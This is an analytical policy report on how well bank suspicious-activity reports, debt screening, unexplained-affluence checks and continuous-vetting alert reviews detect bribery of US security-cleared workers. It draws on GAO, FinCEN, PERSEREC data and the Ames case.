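For the banks in GAO's sample, monitoring and investigating alerts made up about 83 percent of the cost of suspicious activity reporting, while completing and filing the suspicious activity reports (SARs) made up about 7 percent. According to a later Bank Policy Institute survey reported by Consumer Finance Monitor, each SAR took an average of 21.41 hours, ten times FinCEN's estimate. An agency that wants to monitor workers' transactions itself should expect to spend most of its money on staff who rule out false alarms.

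### How much criminal money the system recovers

Other researchers have measured how much criminal money the authorities recover. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime put the share at 0.2 percent in 2011, according to interest.co.nz. Ronald Pol's *Uncomfortable truths?* (2018) compared police figures on seizures with estimates of criminal proceeds in several countries and found shares from 0.1 to 3.3 percent, as Scoop reported. His *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimated that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times the money recovered. That ratio is based on about $3 billion recovered and $300 billion in costs each year, against $3 trillion in criminal income, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021).

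Europol, the European Union's police agency, has published a somewhat higher figure. Paulic reported in *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion* that Europol found seizures equal to 2.2 to 4.4 percent of revenues in nine criminal markets, which it put at €92 billion to €188 billion a year. Europol thought even the larger revenue figure was too low and concluded that the true share was below 2 percent.

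These percentages depend heavily on guesses about the total amount laundered. The United Nations estimates that $800 billion to $2 trillion is laundered worldwide each year, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026), so that range alone could change the percentages by a factor of 2.5. Still, no plausible total would raise a recovery rate of 1 or 2 percent enough to make it good.

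The greater problem with applying the recovery studies to vetting is that they measure the wrong outcome. An agency that learns of a $20,000 bribe in time to remove the worker's access has succeeded even if it never recovers the money. The studies are good evidence that banks and police have not made crime unprofitable, but much weaker evidence of how likely a bank is to notice a particular payment.

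### Finding an unknown suspect and checking a known one

Defenders of the reports argue that they are mainly useful once an investigator has a suspect's name. The clearest evidence comes from IRS Criminal Investigation (IRS-CI), the tax agency's detective branch. According to FinCEN, 88.6 percent of the cases that IRS-CI opened in fiscal 2025 had at least one Bank Secrecy Act filing on the main subject. Only 11.7 percent of its investigations began with a filing.

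The reports also help investigators find accounts. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, agencies that reasonably suspect a person of terrorism or money laundering can ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, to search their records for that person. Requests in fiscal 2025 covered 6,883 people and produced 64,259 positive responses, an average of more than nine per person. Agencies could use this power in a bribed worker's case only if it also involved suspected money laundering or terrorism.

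Investigators rate the reports highly. GAO surveyed staff of six federal law enforcement agencies about their work from 2015 to 2018, and an estimated 72 percent of those who conducted investigations had used the reports. Of those who used them to start investigations, 93 percent had at least occasionally found one that pointed to a possible new suspect, so searches for unknown suspects do sometimes work. In FinCEN's own survey for fiscal 2025, 91 percent of users who search the data called the results valuable for detecting and deterring crime. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organisation, objects that police will always prefer more information to less, and that their approval does not show the system is effective. This is a fair criticism of the survey evidence, but it applies less to the IRS-CI figures, which come from case records, although a filing on a suspect does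 not prove that the filing helped.

A SAR can be very useful for investigating a worker who is already under suspicion, yet almost worthless for screening a whole workforce, partly because its value depends on how likely the worker was to be corrupt before the SAR was found. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a SAR is ten times as likely to appear on a bribed worker as on an honest one. If one worker in 10,000 has taken a bribe, a worker with a SAR still has only about a one in 1,000 chance of being corrupt. If a colleague's tip has already raised the chance to one in four, the same SAR raises it to 77 percent.

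Yield figures also leave out deterrence. Some people almost certainly turn down illicit money because they fear that a bank will report it, but no one can say how large this effect is. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) calls the American system expensive and apparently far from effective, while acknowledging that its effectiveness is hard to measure. Deterrence may be stronger among cleared workers than among other bank customers, because cleared workers know that the government checks their records and that they could lose their careers.

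### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

The Treasury now wants banks to file fewer low-value suspicious activity reports (SARs). In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators published answers to common questions about SARs, according to *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) Updates*, a bulletin from NASCUS, an association of state credit union supervisors. The answers covered structuring, reviews of customers whose suspicious activity continues, and decisions not to file. John Hurley, the Treasury official in charge of financial intelligence, said that SARs should not be "overwhelming the system with noise". In April 2026 FinCEN moved to overhaul the anti-money-laundering rules more generally, The Regulatory Review reported.

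There is a good case for the change. According to *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, by Adams & Reese, a law firm that advises banks, many SARs described large cash sums or unusual but lawful behaviour and left out the context that investigators needed. But the Treasury intends to direct banks' effort towards the most significant threats, and the work FinCEN highlighted for fiscal 2025 concerned cartels, Iran, fentanyl, terrorism, fraud and Chinese money laundering networks. A bank with those priorities may see a single odd deposit in a civil servant's account as unimportant, even though a vetting official would want to know about it.

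Raising the CTR threshold would have a more predictable effect. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972 and, adjusted for inflation, would have been about $72,880 in 2023. GAO calculated that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut filings by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. It recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, and FinCEN agreed. FinCEN should find out how often CTRs contribute to clearance cases before it raises the threshold, because GAO's figures on unused reports cover only use by law enforcement.

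In September 2025 FinCEN encouraged banks to share information with institutions abroad, though banks still cannot share suspicious activity reports (SARs). The shared information could help a bank understand a transfer from an unfamiliar foreign sender. That month FinCEN also postponed to March 2026 the reporting requirements of a rule on residential property transfers. In the meantime, it renewed orders requiring title insurers in certain areas to identify the people behind shell companies that buy homes without a loan.

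AI may push the number of suspicious activity reports (SARs) back up. In April 2026, Thomson Reuters reported a warning that AI agents at banks will guarantee more SARs, though not necessarily better ones. If that happens, a SAR on a cleared worker will become weaker evidence of wrongdoing, because banks will file them on more innocent workers.

### How far the benchmark applies to cleared workers

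An agency using continuous vetting has some clear advantages over a bank. The program covers around five million people, whose names and Social Security numbers the government already holds, so searching for reports on any one of them is quick and inexpensive. The agency knows the worker's salary, foreign contacts and access to secrets. It can also question the worker. Once it has credible evidence of unexplained affluence, it can use the worker's consent to request full bank records.

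An agency can search for a cleared worker the way IRS-CI searches for its subjects, but the worker is not a known suspect. The odds of finding something are therefore no better than in a search of the general population, or worse, since the government has already screened these workers for honesty. The Bank Policy Institute survey offers a rough parallel. In 2017 the banks had about 2.36 million customers classed as high risk. About 6 percent of them, at the median, were the subject of a SAR, and 0.3 percent drew a follow-up from law enforcement. Serious cases should be even rarer among cleared workers, whom agencies selected for being low risk.

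A bank that sees a payment also may not know that its customer has a clearance, let alone which foreign government would pay for what the customer knows. The agency knows both, but it sees the payment only if the bank finds it suspicious without knowing either.

In fiscal 2025, 27.4 percent of the FBI's active public corruption investigations had links to SARs or CTRs, according to FinCEN. If bribed cleared workers resemble the subjects of those investigations, bank reports would expose at most about a quarter of them, even if every later step in detection worked perfectly. The real ceiling could be higher, because some of the FBI's subjects are presumably innocent and the count may include only reports from that year. It could also be lower, because some reports will concern something other than the bribe, and because the FBI may have found some of its subjects through the reports. On this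 evidence, agencies should plan on learning about most bribes from something other than a bank report.

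## Debt and unexplained affluence as warning signs

A worker's finances may reveal a bribe even if no bank reports it. Security officials look for debt that the worker cannot or will not pay, which suggests that the worker may be open to a bribe. They also look for unexplained affluence, which means spending or assets that the worker's known lawful income cannot account for. This suggests that the worker may already have taken a bribe.

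Officials can act on a debt before any crime occurs, and a repayment plan may be all the worker needs. But most people in debt will never meet a recruiter. Unexplained affluence points more directly to a crime, but it tends to appear late, after the worker has given the recruiter something in return for the money.

### Guideline F

Both signs come under Guideline F of SEAD 4, which the Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) reprints in full. Under the guideline, debt is a concern because people who live beyond their means or fail to pay what they owe may lack self-control or judgement, or be unwilling to follow rules. They are also at greater risk of raising money illegally. Unexplained affluence is a concern because the money may come from crime, including espionage.

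The guideline lists nine conditions that may disqualify a worker and seven that may lessen the concern. The table groups them by subject, but omits one mitigating condition that can apply to any of the disqualifying ones: the behaviour was long ago, rare or unlikely to recur, and no longer casts doubt on the worker.

| Subject | What raises a concern | What may lessen it |
|---|---|---|
| Debt and overspending | Inability to pay debts; unwillingness to pay them; a history of not meeting obligations; consistent spending beyond one's means | Causes largely beyond the worker's control, such as job loss, illness or divorce, if the worker acted responsibly; counselling, with clear signs of progress; a good-faith effort to repay; a reasonable, documented dispute over the debt |
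| Gambling | Borrowing or making large transactions to gamble or to pay gambling debts; hiding losses or other problems that gambling has caused | Counselling, with clear signs of progress |
| Tax | Failing to file or pay income tax, or filing a fraudulent return | An arrangement with the tax authority that the worker is keeping to |
| Financial dishonesty | Embezzlement, expense fraud, false loan statements and similar practices | No specific condition |
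| Unexplained affluence | A standard of living, a rise in net worth or money transfers that do not fit known legal income | A legal source for the money |

The guideline sets no dollar amount for either sign, so adjudicators have to decide how much debt or wealth is too much. A worker can answer a concern about debt in several ways, but in practice can answer one about recent affluence only by showing that the money came from a lawful source.

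The U.S. Army's *Financial Considerations* reproduces an older version of the guideline, which listed "unexplained affluence" but didn't explain how to recognise it. That version also described such wealth as "often linked" to the proceeds of crime. The current version says only that the money may come from crime, and it lists living standards, net worth and transfers for officials to examine.

### Comparing income with spending

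Testing for affluence is a matter of simple accounting. Whatever a household spends or adds to its wealth in a year has to come from somewhere:

unexplained money = spending + change in net worth − known lawful income

Net worth is everything the household owns minus everything it owes. Assets count at the price the household paid, because a rise in a house's value costs its owner nothing. Income means take-home pay, including a spouse's, plus any gifts and inheritances.

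In an invented example, a single worker takes home $80,000 a year, spends $68,000 and saves $12,000, so the formula gives zero. The next year, with the same pay and living costs, the worker saves another $12,000 and also buys a $90,000 boat without a loan. Net worth has risen by $102,000, and the formula gives $68,000 + $102,000 − $80,000, or $90,000 of unexplained money. If the worker had paid for the boat from old savings, those savings would have fallen by $90,000 and the result would again be zero. The investigator therefore needs account balances from before and after the purchase, which are seldom available unless the worker is already under suspicion.

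A small regular payment is much harder to find. Suppose the same worker receives $400 a month from a recruiter and spends it all. That is $4,800 a year in unexplained money, but no investigator can estimate a household's spending that precisely. If the estimates have a typical error (a standard deviation) of $7,000, a rule that flags gaps above $14,000 will still catch the worker with the boat, but it will catch only about 9 percent of workers with this smaller extra income, and it will also flag 2 percent of honest workers. Lowering the threshold to $4,800 would catch half of the workers with the extra income, but it would also flag a quarter of honest workers.

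Comparing several years together helps somewhat. Over ten years the payments add up to $48,000, while the typical error grows only to about $22,000 if each year's error is independent. Often the errors won't be independent, because an investigator who overestimates a frugal family's living costs one year will probably do so every year. Luckey and colleagues found a related weakness in behavioural approaches to insider threats, most of which have little or no baseline data on what is normal.

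James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, wrote 30 papers between 1997 and 2008 for a contact who worked for the Chinese government (Herbig, 2017, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*). A friend, Tai Shen Kuo, passed on payments of $800 to $1,500 per paper. From 2001 Fondren again held a Top Secret clearance, as deputy director of a military liaison office in Washington. Prosecutors later described the papers as thinly disguised versions of classified reports. The payments were small, at most $45,000 over eleven years, or about $340 a month, and they looked like lawful income because Fondren ran a consulting business. Kuo was its only client, so an investigator would have learned more by asking who the clients were than by adding up Fondren's spending.

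### What colleagues noticed about Aldrich Ames

Even without a precise estimate, it was clear that CIA officer Aldrich Ames was living beyond his salary. He began selling secrets to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, in April 1985, and the FBI arrested him in February 1994. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), he received about $2.5 million. He earned less than $70,000 a year but bought a new Jaguar and paid $540,000 in cash for a house, more than seven years' gross pay.

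Ames's colleagues noticed his wealth while he was working in Rome, from 1986 to 1989. He and his wife, Rosario, travelled widely in Europe. One colleague knew that their telephone bills came to $5,000 a month, which would have used up most of Ames's gross salary. Another officer called the spending "blatantly excessive" and recalled that everyone talked about it.

The security officer in Rome raised Ames's spending and drinking with the senior CIA officer there. No action followed, because Ames had given people the impression that Rosario's family was wealthy. Nobody in Rome appears to have asked for proof of that wealth. Nobody recorded the concerns in his personnel or security file either, so officials who relied on those files when he returned to Washington in 1989 had no warning about his finances.

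The CIA handled another employee's spending differently. The employee worked in the agency's Soviet and East European division, had known about some of the operations the KGB had exposed, and had a history of difficult polygraph tests. In 1988 a colleague reported that the employee was spending large sums. The agency opened a financial investigation and confirmed that the spending far exceeded the employee's salary, but the employee showed that a spouse had inherited the money. The CIA still removed the employee from sensitive operations. The inquiry lasted a year and took up much of the time of the only investigator assigned to find out who had betrayed the agency's Soviet sources, a search that should have led to Ames.

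The agency was also short of investigative and financial skills. When it set up a four-person team in October 1986 to study its losses, managers did not require any member to have training in either area. By December 1990 an internal memo had described Ames's unexplained wealth. He was then working in the CIA's Counterintelligence Center, and he was not arrested for more than three years. The committee accused the agency of "gross negligence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Blasts CIA Over Ames Case* (1994).

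Detection in the Ames case failed mainly at review. Ames left plenty of signs and people reported some of them, but nobody tested his explanation that the money came from his wife Rosario's family. Continuous vetting would not necessarily have done better, because credit reports miss cash purchases and office gossip reaches the system only if somebody submits it. Only proof of the family money would have settled the question early, and an official would have had to ask for it.

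Financial records became much more useful once the FBI had a suspect. Agents found that Ames had deposited about $22,800 in the first week of June 1993, just after the KGB's successor service left a package of cash for him. He deposited another $43,200 in early November, after meeting his handler in Bogotá. The timing made the deposits strong evidence, but investigators could recognize that only because they were already watching him.

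Ames could also have looked short of money. He had received more than $1.8 million by May 1989, but in June 1992 he complained to his handlers that he badly needed money and had been selling investments to meet his expenses. A worker who gets used to living on a recruiter's money can run short of it, so signs of financial strain don't rule out a bribe.

### What American spies received and why they spied

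Very few American spies earned as much as Ames. Herbig's figures come from a database at the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). Herbig used public sources to study 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences, and grouped them by when their offences began. Most passed, or tried to pass, secrets to a foreign government, but some leaked information or broke export laws.

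| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Money was the sole or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Money was one of the motives | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Received nothing | 35% | 60% | 68% |
| Received $100,000 or more | 19% | 7% | 6% |

The two rows on payment cover only the 172 people whose payments are known. Money played some part in 37 of the 67 cases in the most recent group. Herbig's summary gives money as a motive for 28 percent of that group, but that figure is a share of all the motives recorded, not of people. Divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, were almost as common as money as a main motive in this group, at 35 percent.

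Of the 172, 94 received nothing. The authorities stopped about half of these before they could pass on any information, and another quarter acted from ideology or loyalty and did not seek payment. Of the 78 who were paid, 28 received less than $10,000, 32 received between $10,000 and $100,000, and 18 received more. Four of those 18 made at least a million dollars: Ames, Walker, Larry Wu-Tai Chin and Clyde Conrad. The FBI agent Robert Hanssen is not among the four.

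Even a very good test for affluence would probably have missed most paid spies. A payment of $100,000 or more should show in a salaried worker's finances if the worker spends it within a few years, but fewer than a quarter of paid spies received that much. Money that a spy has not yet collected is even harder to detect. By 1989 the KGB had set aside another $900,000 for Ames in Moscow, which had no effect on how he lived.

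The database contains only people who were caught, so it may miss spies who took large sums but lived quietly enough that nobody suspected them. Cases can also take years to surface. In 2008 PERSEREC reported that no American was known to have received payment for spying since 2000, yet Fondren had been taking money throughout that period.

Herbig's data on how the authorities caught these people also suggest that financial monitoring played a modest role. Tips and surveillance made up about three-fifths of the known methods. Herbig lists financial analysis among several methods in a miscellaneous category, and describes it as analysing someone already under suspicion. These figures are less reliable than those on payment, because counterintelligence agencies often conceal how they identified a spy.

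### How well debt predicts betrayal

Financial need is a more common motive than greed among known spies. Herbig's earlier PERSEREC study, from 2008, found that debt or similar need motivated 36 percent of spies who began before 1980, 40 percent of those who began in the 1980s and 30 percent of those who began later. Greed motivated 6 to 11 percent. Only 3 to 5 percent had declared bankruptcy, so a check limited to bankruptcies would have found few of those in need.

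These figures appear in EASI Consult (2010), a consulting firm's review of the research behind Guideline F that ODNI released in 2016. They cannot show whether debt predicts espionage, because Herbig did not compare spies with people who never spied, many of whom also have debts.

A 2003 study by Thompson compared 40 caught spies with 40 members of the intelligence community matched for age, sex, education, and marital and military status. Nineteen of the spies had financial problems, meaning a bankruptcy, repossession, foreclosure, debt lawsuit or payment more than 90 days late. Only four of the comparison group did. This nearly fivefold difference is the best direct evidence that debt is linked to espionage. But the samples are small enough that the true rate among people like the comparison group could be anywhere from about 3 to 24 percent. Thompson also collected the information after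 the spies had been caught. Some of the problems may have started after the spying did, or made the spies easier to catch.

If the 10 percent rate in the comparison group held across the roughly five million people in continuous vetting, about half a million would have such problems. Almost all would be honest, since Taylor and Snow (2010) estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason.

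Oppler and colleagues published a larger study in 2008 that avoids the problem of hindsight. They looked at later financial misconduct at work among 2,519 federal employees who had reported their financial history on a security questionnaire. The misconduct included theft, misuse of funds and taking illegal payments, which makes the study unusually relevant to bribery. It also included failing to pay debts, so the study partly used old debts to predict new ones.

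| Financial history | Later misconduct | No misconduct | Share with misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 147 | 322 | 31.3% |
| No problems reported | 371 | 1,679 | 18.1% |

Employees with a troubled history were more likely to misbehave, but the correlation was only 0.13, which is weak by social science standards. Screening these employees for past debt would have flagged 469 people, 69 percent of whom had no recorded misconduct. It would also have missed 72 percent of the employees who did misbehave.

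EASI Consult concluded that financial problems are a common risk factor but that none of the direct studies shows how accurately they predict a security violation. Unexplained affluence has even less research behind it. Thompson's definition of financial problems and Oppler's measures cover only debts and related legal troubles. The case for watching affluence rests on reasoning and examples such as Ames rather than on a measured success rate.

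Background investigations also suggest that debt screening mostly finds people whose only problem is money. In a sample of 4,247 investigations opened in 2008, Guideline F, which covers finances, produced 846 issues, more than any other guideline except foreign influence. EASI Consult found that of 113 people with an important financial issue, no more than 12 also had an important issue under any one other guideline. If debt were usually a symptom of wider untrustworthiness, more of them should have had criminal or personal conduct issues too. Some must have spent carelessly, but most gave investigators little other reason to doubt them.

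### Debt as a reason to offer help

The best argument for debt screening is that it can do some good even if it doesn't predict betrayal. An agency that learns early that a worker is behind on a mortgage can refer the worker to counselling. Relieving the debt might also remove a reason to seek a buyer for classified information. This may matter even where no recruiter is looking for targets, because 60 percent of the spies who began after 1990 volunteered.

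Whether that works depends on why debt and betrayal go together. If the need for money pushes people into crime, paying off the debt should reduce the risk. But debt may instead reflect a trait such as poor self-control, which would remain after the debt was paid. EASI Consult found some support for both explanations. In one study, convicted white-collar criminals scored well below comparable managers on scales of responsibility and respect for social norms. Oppler and colleagues also attributed their result to low self-control, but they did not measure it.

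Guideline F is closer to the second explanation. It treats a debt more leniently if illness or a lost job caused it, because such a debt reveals little about character. But a worker with ruinous medical bills may need money as badly as one who gambled it away, and a recruiter could exploit either. So officials should also offer help to workers who aren't to blame for their debts, even when the debt is no reason to withdraw a clearance.

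The evidence on whether help lasts is mixed. EASI Consult reports relapse rates of 19 to 34 percent after bankruptcy counselling but 92 percent after treatment for compulsive gambling. Another study in the same review found that only 14.5 percent of treated gamblers relapsed within a year, so the gambling figure may depend heavily on how long researchers follow patients. None of this research tested whether people who get their finances under control become less likely to betray secrets. Even if they do, debt relief could not have prevented most known cases, because financial need was a motive for only 30 to 40 percent of the spies in Herbig's earlier study.

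Early help also depends on workers being willing to ask for it. Someone who expects to lose a clearance over a missed payment has a strong reason to hide the problem, and perhaps to borrow from a person who will later want a favour. Guideline F treats counselling and voluntary repayment as mitigating factors, and security officers should explain this before anyone is in trouble. Continuous vetting makes it easier for workers to meet these conditions, because it can now reveal a missed payment while the debt is still small enough to repay.

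## How alerts are reviewed and how many lead to action

Continuous vetting can pick up a missed payment or a bank report within days, but a person still has to work out what the alert means. This work covers the last two steps of the detection chain, review and timely action. The number of alerts has grown much faster than the number of workers in the programme, and probably only one alert in many thousands has anything to do with a bribe.

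### From alert to decision

Suppose a bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) on an engineer at a defence contractor who holds a Top Secret clearance. The report describes several transfers from a sender the bank could not identify. The automated checks find the report and produce an alert.

DCSA staff first validate the alert by confirming that the record is genuine, meets the criteria for review, and concerns this engineer rather than someone with a similar name. A Social Security number usually confirms identity in financial records, but some court records contain only a name and date of birth. For arrests, DCSA is turning to Rap Back, an FBI service that uses fingerprints to monitor criminal records continuously. This should reduce mistaken identity, but only in criminal alerts. DCSA is adding contractor staff in phases, starting with those whose fingerprints have been on file since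 May 2018, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026).

Staff then check whether the engineer or anyone else has already reported the information. If so, the alert is not actionable. This sensibly avoids investigating the same debt twice, but it could mislead reviewers in a bribery case. If a colleague has already reported the engineer's unexplained spending, a SAR on the engineer's account is more significant than it would be alone, and reviewers who treat the two as the same information would likely set aside one of their best leads.

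Reviewers then sort the alerts by urgency. An alert that points to an imminent threat may lead the agency to remove the worker's access at once, while a single late payment can wait. A suspicious activity report (SAR) that describes unexplained transfers falls between the two, and a reviewer may need to know what the person works on to judge its urgency.

Someone then has to contact the worker. DCSA has had trouble reaching some workers, and contractors think they could help. In September 2026, LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH, urged DCSA to involve facility security officers, the employees who run security at each cleared company (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). The officer can reach the worker in person and may know about a recent inheritance or divorce. Involving the officer seems clearly right for an ordinary debt. It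 is riskier in a suspected bribery case, because the officer might accidentally warn the worker and is not legally allowed to know that a SAR exists.

Agencies also need rules on what they may tell a contractor about an employee who could be an insider threat. At the committee's March 2026 meeting, Coleman complained that ODNI's policy on sharing this information had been in development for more than three years. ODNI replied that the text was final but the Director had not yet signed it. Until the policy takes effect, a company may keep giving sensitive work to someone the government already has doubts about.

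If the engineer's answer does not resolve the matter, investigators gather more records and conduct interviews. An adjudicator then applies the SEAD 4 guidelines to what they find. The Department of Energy, which runs its own clearance programme for nuclear work, orders a full reinvestigation only when it cannot resolve an alert or a worker's self-report.

An adjudicator who intends to revoke a contractor employee's clearance prepares a statement of reasons, which sets out the facts and the guidelines they fall under. Lawyers review it at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), which is independent of DCSA and reports to the department's general counsel. The employee can answer the statement, ask for a hearing before an administrative judge and appeal the judge's decision. Contractor employees have had these protections for 65 years, and the department is working to extend them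 to soldiers and its own civilian employees.

The process takes months, so an agency that waits for the final decision before suspending access gives a bribed worker time to finish what they were bribed to do, but suspending everyone with an alert would take thousands of honest people off their work. Honest workers can lose out even without formal suspension. Unresolved alerts have kept some contractor employees from moving to new positions or programmes, as Coleman told the committee in September.

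### How many alerts there are

DCSA's systems produced about 30,000 alerts requiring review per quarter in fiscal 2023 and more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025, according to Czyz. Growth in enrolment explains little of this increase, because enrolment was already about four million in late 2021 and has not passed five million since. The number of alerts per hundred enrolled people therefore rose from about 0.75 a quarter to between 2 and 2.5.

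The threefold rise in two years is probably due to the system searching more records, rather than to worse behavior by cleared workers. The move from state 1.25 to state 1.5 added data sources, each of which can reveal old problems as well as recent ones. If that explains the rise, some of it should be temporary, because the system will eventually work through the old problems. Rap Back and the other additions planned for state 2.0 could then cause another temporary rise.

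The number of alerts after mid-2025 is less clear. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics FY2026-Q3* charts alerts up to June 2026 but prints no values on the bars. The chart's scale runs to 180,000, as it did in the Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics FY2026-Q2*. Software usually fits the scale to the tallest bar, which suggests that at least one quarter had 150,000 alerts or more. This is weak evidence, because the designer may have chosen a round number.

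According to the Performance Accountability Council, continuous vetting produces an average of about 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred enrolled people each quarter. Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says* (2025) reports that officials said they had enrolled roughly four million clearance holders. Together these figures imply about 45,000 new alerts a quarter, or 181,000 a year. With more than 100,000 alerts in total, fewer than half would contain anything new. The estimate is rough because the council does not say what period the average covers, and a long period would understate the current rate.

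Officials already knew the information in most alerts from the worker or another person. This suggests that many workers do report their arrests and debts, but it also means that staff spend time confirming what is already known. The council's charts divide alerts only into new and already reported, without separating financial alerts from criminal ones, so they do not show how many of the 45,000 concern money, or how many concern money coming in.

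### The growing queue for investigation

Many alerts need only a phone call or a document, but the rest go to DCSA's investigators. The backlog of these follow-up investigations grew from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026. That increase of 18,000 equals 40 percent of the new alerts expected in a quarter, and it would be surprising if so many new alerts suddenly needed an investigation. DCSA may instead have sent investigators a batch of older alerts, or begun using follow-up investigations for serious cases it previously handled as periodic reinvestigations.

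How long a worker's case waits depends on how many investigations DCSA completes, which the council does not report. The last case in the queue would wait three months if DCSA completed 27,000 a quarter and nine months if it completed 9,000, unless DCSA moved the case forward.

The queue for all investigations also grew, from about 100,700 cases at the end of March 2026 to more than 152,000 by the end of June. DCSA was aiming for about 80,000 by the end of September. The council attributes the growth to the influx of alerts and a surge in requests from the military and other agencies. But a footnote to its chart limits the count to initial investigations, which suggests that alerts are not included. Even if they are, they account for only about a third of the increase.

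Faster investigations can also lengthen the queue for adjudication. At the end of September 2025, about 24,000 contractor cases were with investigators and 5,800 were with adjudicators, according to DCSA slides that the Information Security Oversight Office published. By 21 February 2026, the number with investigators had fallen to 13,500, but the number with adjudicators had doubled to about 12,000. Donna McLeod, a DCSA policy adviser, said the faster investigations had sent adjudicators a massive influx of cases. These cases are clearance applications and reinvestigations, not alerts, but alerts that need a formal decision presumably have to wait for the same adjudicators.

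Automation could free some of the reviewers' time. In 2025, a system called eVetting produced more than 102,000 favourable decisions at 34 agencies in simple cases that a person would otherwise have had to review. A reasonable next step would be to extend it to alerts about late payments that the worker has since made up. It should not close alerts about unexplained money, because a bribe may well look like a simple case until somebody asks where the money came from.

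### How long a worker keeps access

For bribery, the most useful measure of speed is the time between a valid alert and the loss of access. ODNI requires agencies to report this, but only for alerts that indicate an imminent threat. GAO checked the figures from seven agencies for the third quarter of fiscal 2024 and found that six supplied incomplete data. One of the six was DCSA, which runs most of the country's continuous vetting. It could not show how quickly its most urgent alerts led to action because its computer systems do not record the information.

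GAO could examine six agencies' data on how long they take to adjudicate an alert, and all six sets were also inaccurate or incomplete. Some of the errors come from definitions. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, reported 839 Top Secret decisions on contractor staff in the quarter, but its case files showed 142. Officials had counted continuous vetting decisions in a category meant for initial investigations and reinvestigations. Of all the clearance statistics GAO checked, 63 percent were inaccurate or incomplete.

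Processing times for background investigations give a rough idea of the delay. By mid-2026 DCSA was completing the fastest 90 percent of investigations for Top Secret and other high-risk posts in 60 days. Adjudication of such cases took another 40 days in late fiscal 2025. If a follow-up investigation took as long as an initial one, a Top Secret holder would wait about 100 days for a decision, not counting validation and any time in a queue. The wait could be shorter, because investigators need to resolve only one issue, or longer, because that issue is by definition difficult.

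The Department of Energy's experience suggests that the hard cases can take much longer. In the slowest month of 2025, its reinvestigations of contractor staff with Top Secret clearances took an average of 387 days, excluding the slowest tenth. Jaime Gordon, the department's representative on the committee, linked the long times to continuous vetting, since the department now reinvestigates only people with an unresolved problem. The department reported only 50 reinvestigation decisions on contractor staff in the last quarter of 2025, down from 409 in the first. A year is still too long to leave a suspected worker with access, so in these cases early suspension matters more than the final decision.

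### Why the Department of Homeland Security's figures look so different

At the committee's September 2026 meeting, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reported handling more than 500,000 alerts in the previous quarter, with an average review time of 13 days. It rated 92 percent of them low risk, 6 percent medium and 2 percent high, according to Jamison. Taken at face value, the total means that DHS alone had several times as many alerts as DCSA, which serves most of the government.

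The figure is hard to reconcile with the size of the department's programme. DHS had 336,792 people in continuous vetting, according to its slides for the March meeting, so 500,000 alerts in a quarter would be about 150 per hundred people, compared with about 2.5 at DCSA. The high-risk alerts alone would number 10,000 a quarter, or one for every 34 people, which is implausibly many if they were all real emergencies.

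The March slides also listed alerts by component, such as the Coast Guard and the Secret Service. Those numbers add up to only about 15,000, apparently for one quarter, or 4.5 per hundred people, which is much closer to DCSA's rate. In March, the fastest component took about 15 days on average to adjudicate an alert and the slowest took 71, so a department-wide average of 13 days would be a large improvement in six months.

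DHS may have counted only validated alerts in March but every raw match between a person and a record in September, including those that software or a quick glance could dismiss. That would explain both the jump in volume and the drop in time. The September number might also cover more than one quarter, or Jamison's account, which relays a report by Federal News Network, might contain an error. In any case, the figures should not be added to DCSA's or used to compare the two workforces.

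Even with a consistent count, the two agencies' categories would differ, because DHS rates alerts by risk while DCSA separates new information from old. A drunk-driving arrest that the worker reported the next morning could be medium risk for DHS and not actionable for DCSA. A SAR about a modest unexplained transfer might be actionable for DCSA but low risk for DHS, in which case a bribe could easily be among the 92 percent.

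### How many cases end in the loss of a clearance

Very few people lose a clearance through the formal process. Perry Russell-Hunter, DOHA's director, told the committee in March 2026 that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. DOHA had reviewed 1,024 statements of reasons over the past year and rejected 90 (about 9 percent) as factually or legally inaccurate. It completed 95 percent of these reviews in under 45 days.

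These figures allow a rough estimate of how often an alert leads to a formal attempt to remove a clearance. At the average rate, the 948,000 contractor employees in continuous vetting would generate about 43,000 new alerts a year. Even if all 1,024 statements had begun with an alert, only about 2.4 percent of new alerts would have led to a statement. If contractors do have alerts at the average rate, the true share must be lower, because some of the statements concerned people applying for their first clearance.

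The yield is in the same range as the large banks' 4 percent, and here too it does not mean that the system is failing. Most alerts concern debts, arrests and similar problems that a worker can explain or put right, and the guidelines are designed to allow this. Some workers also lose access without a statement of reasons because they resign, or their employer dismisses them or moves them to work that needs no clearance. A bribed worker who resigned when questioned about an alert would not appear in DOHA's count, even though the alert had led to the loss of access.

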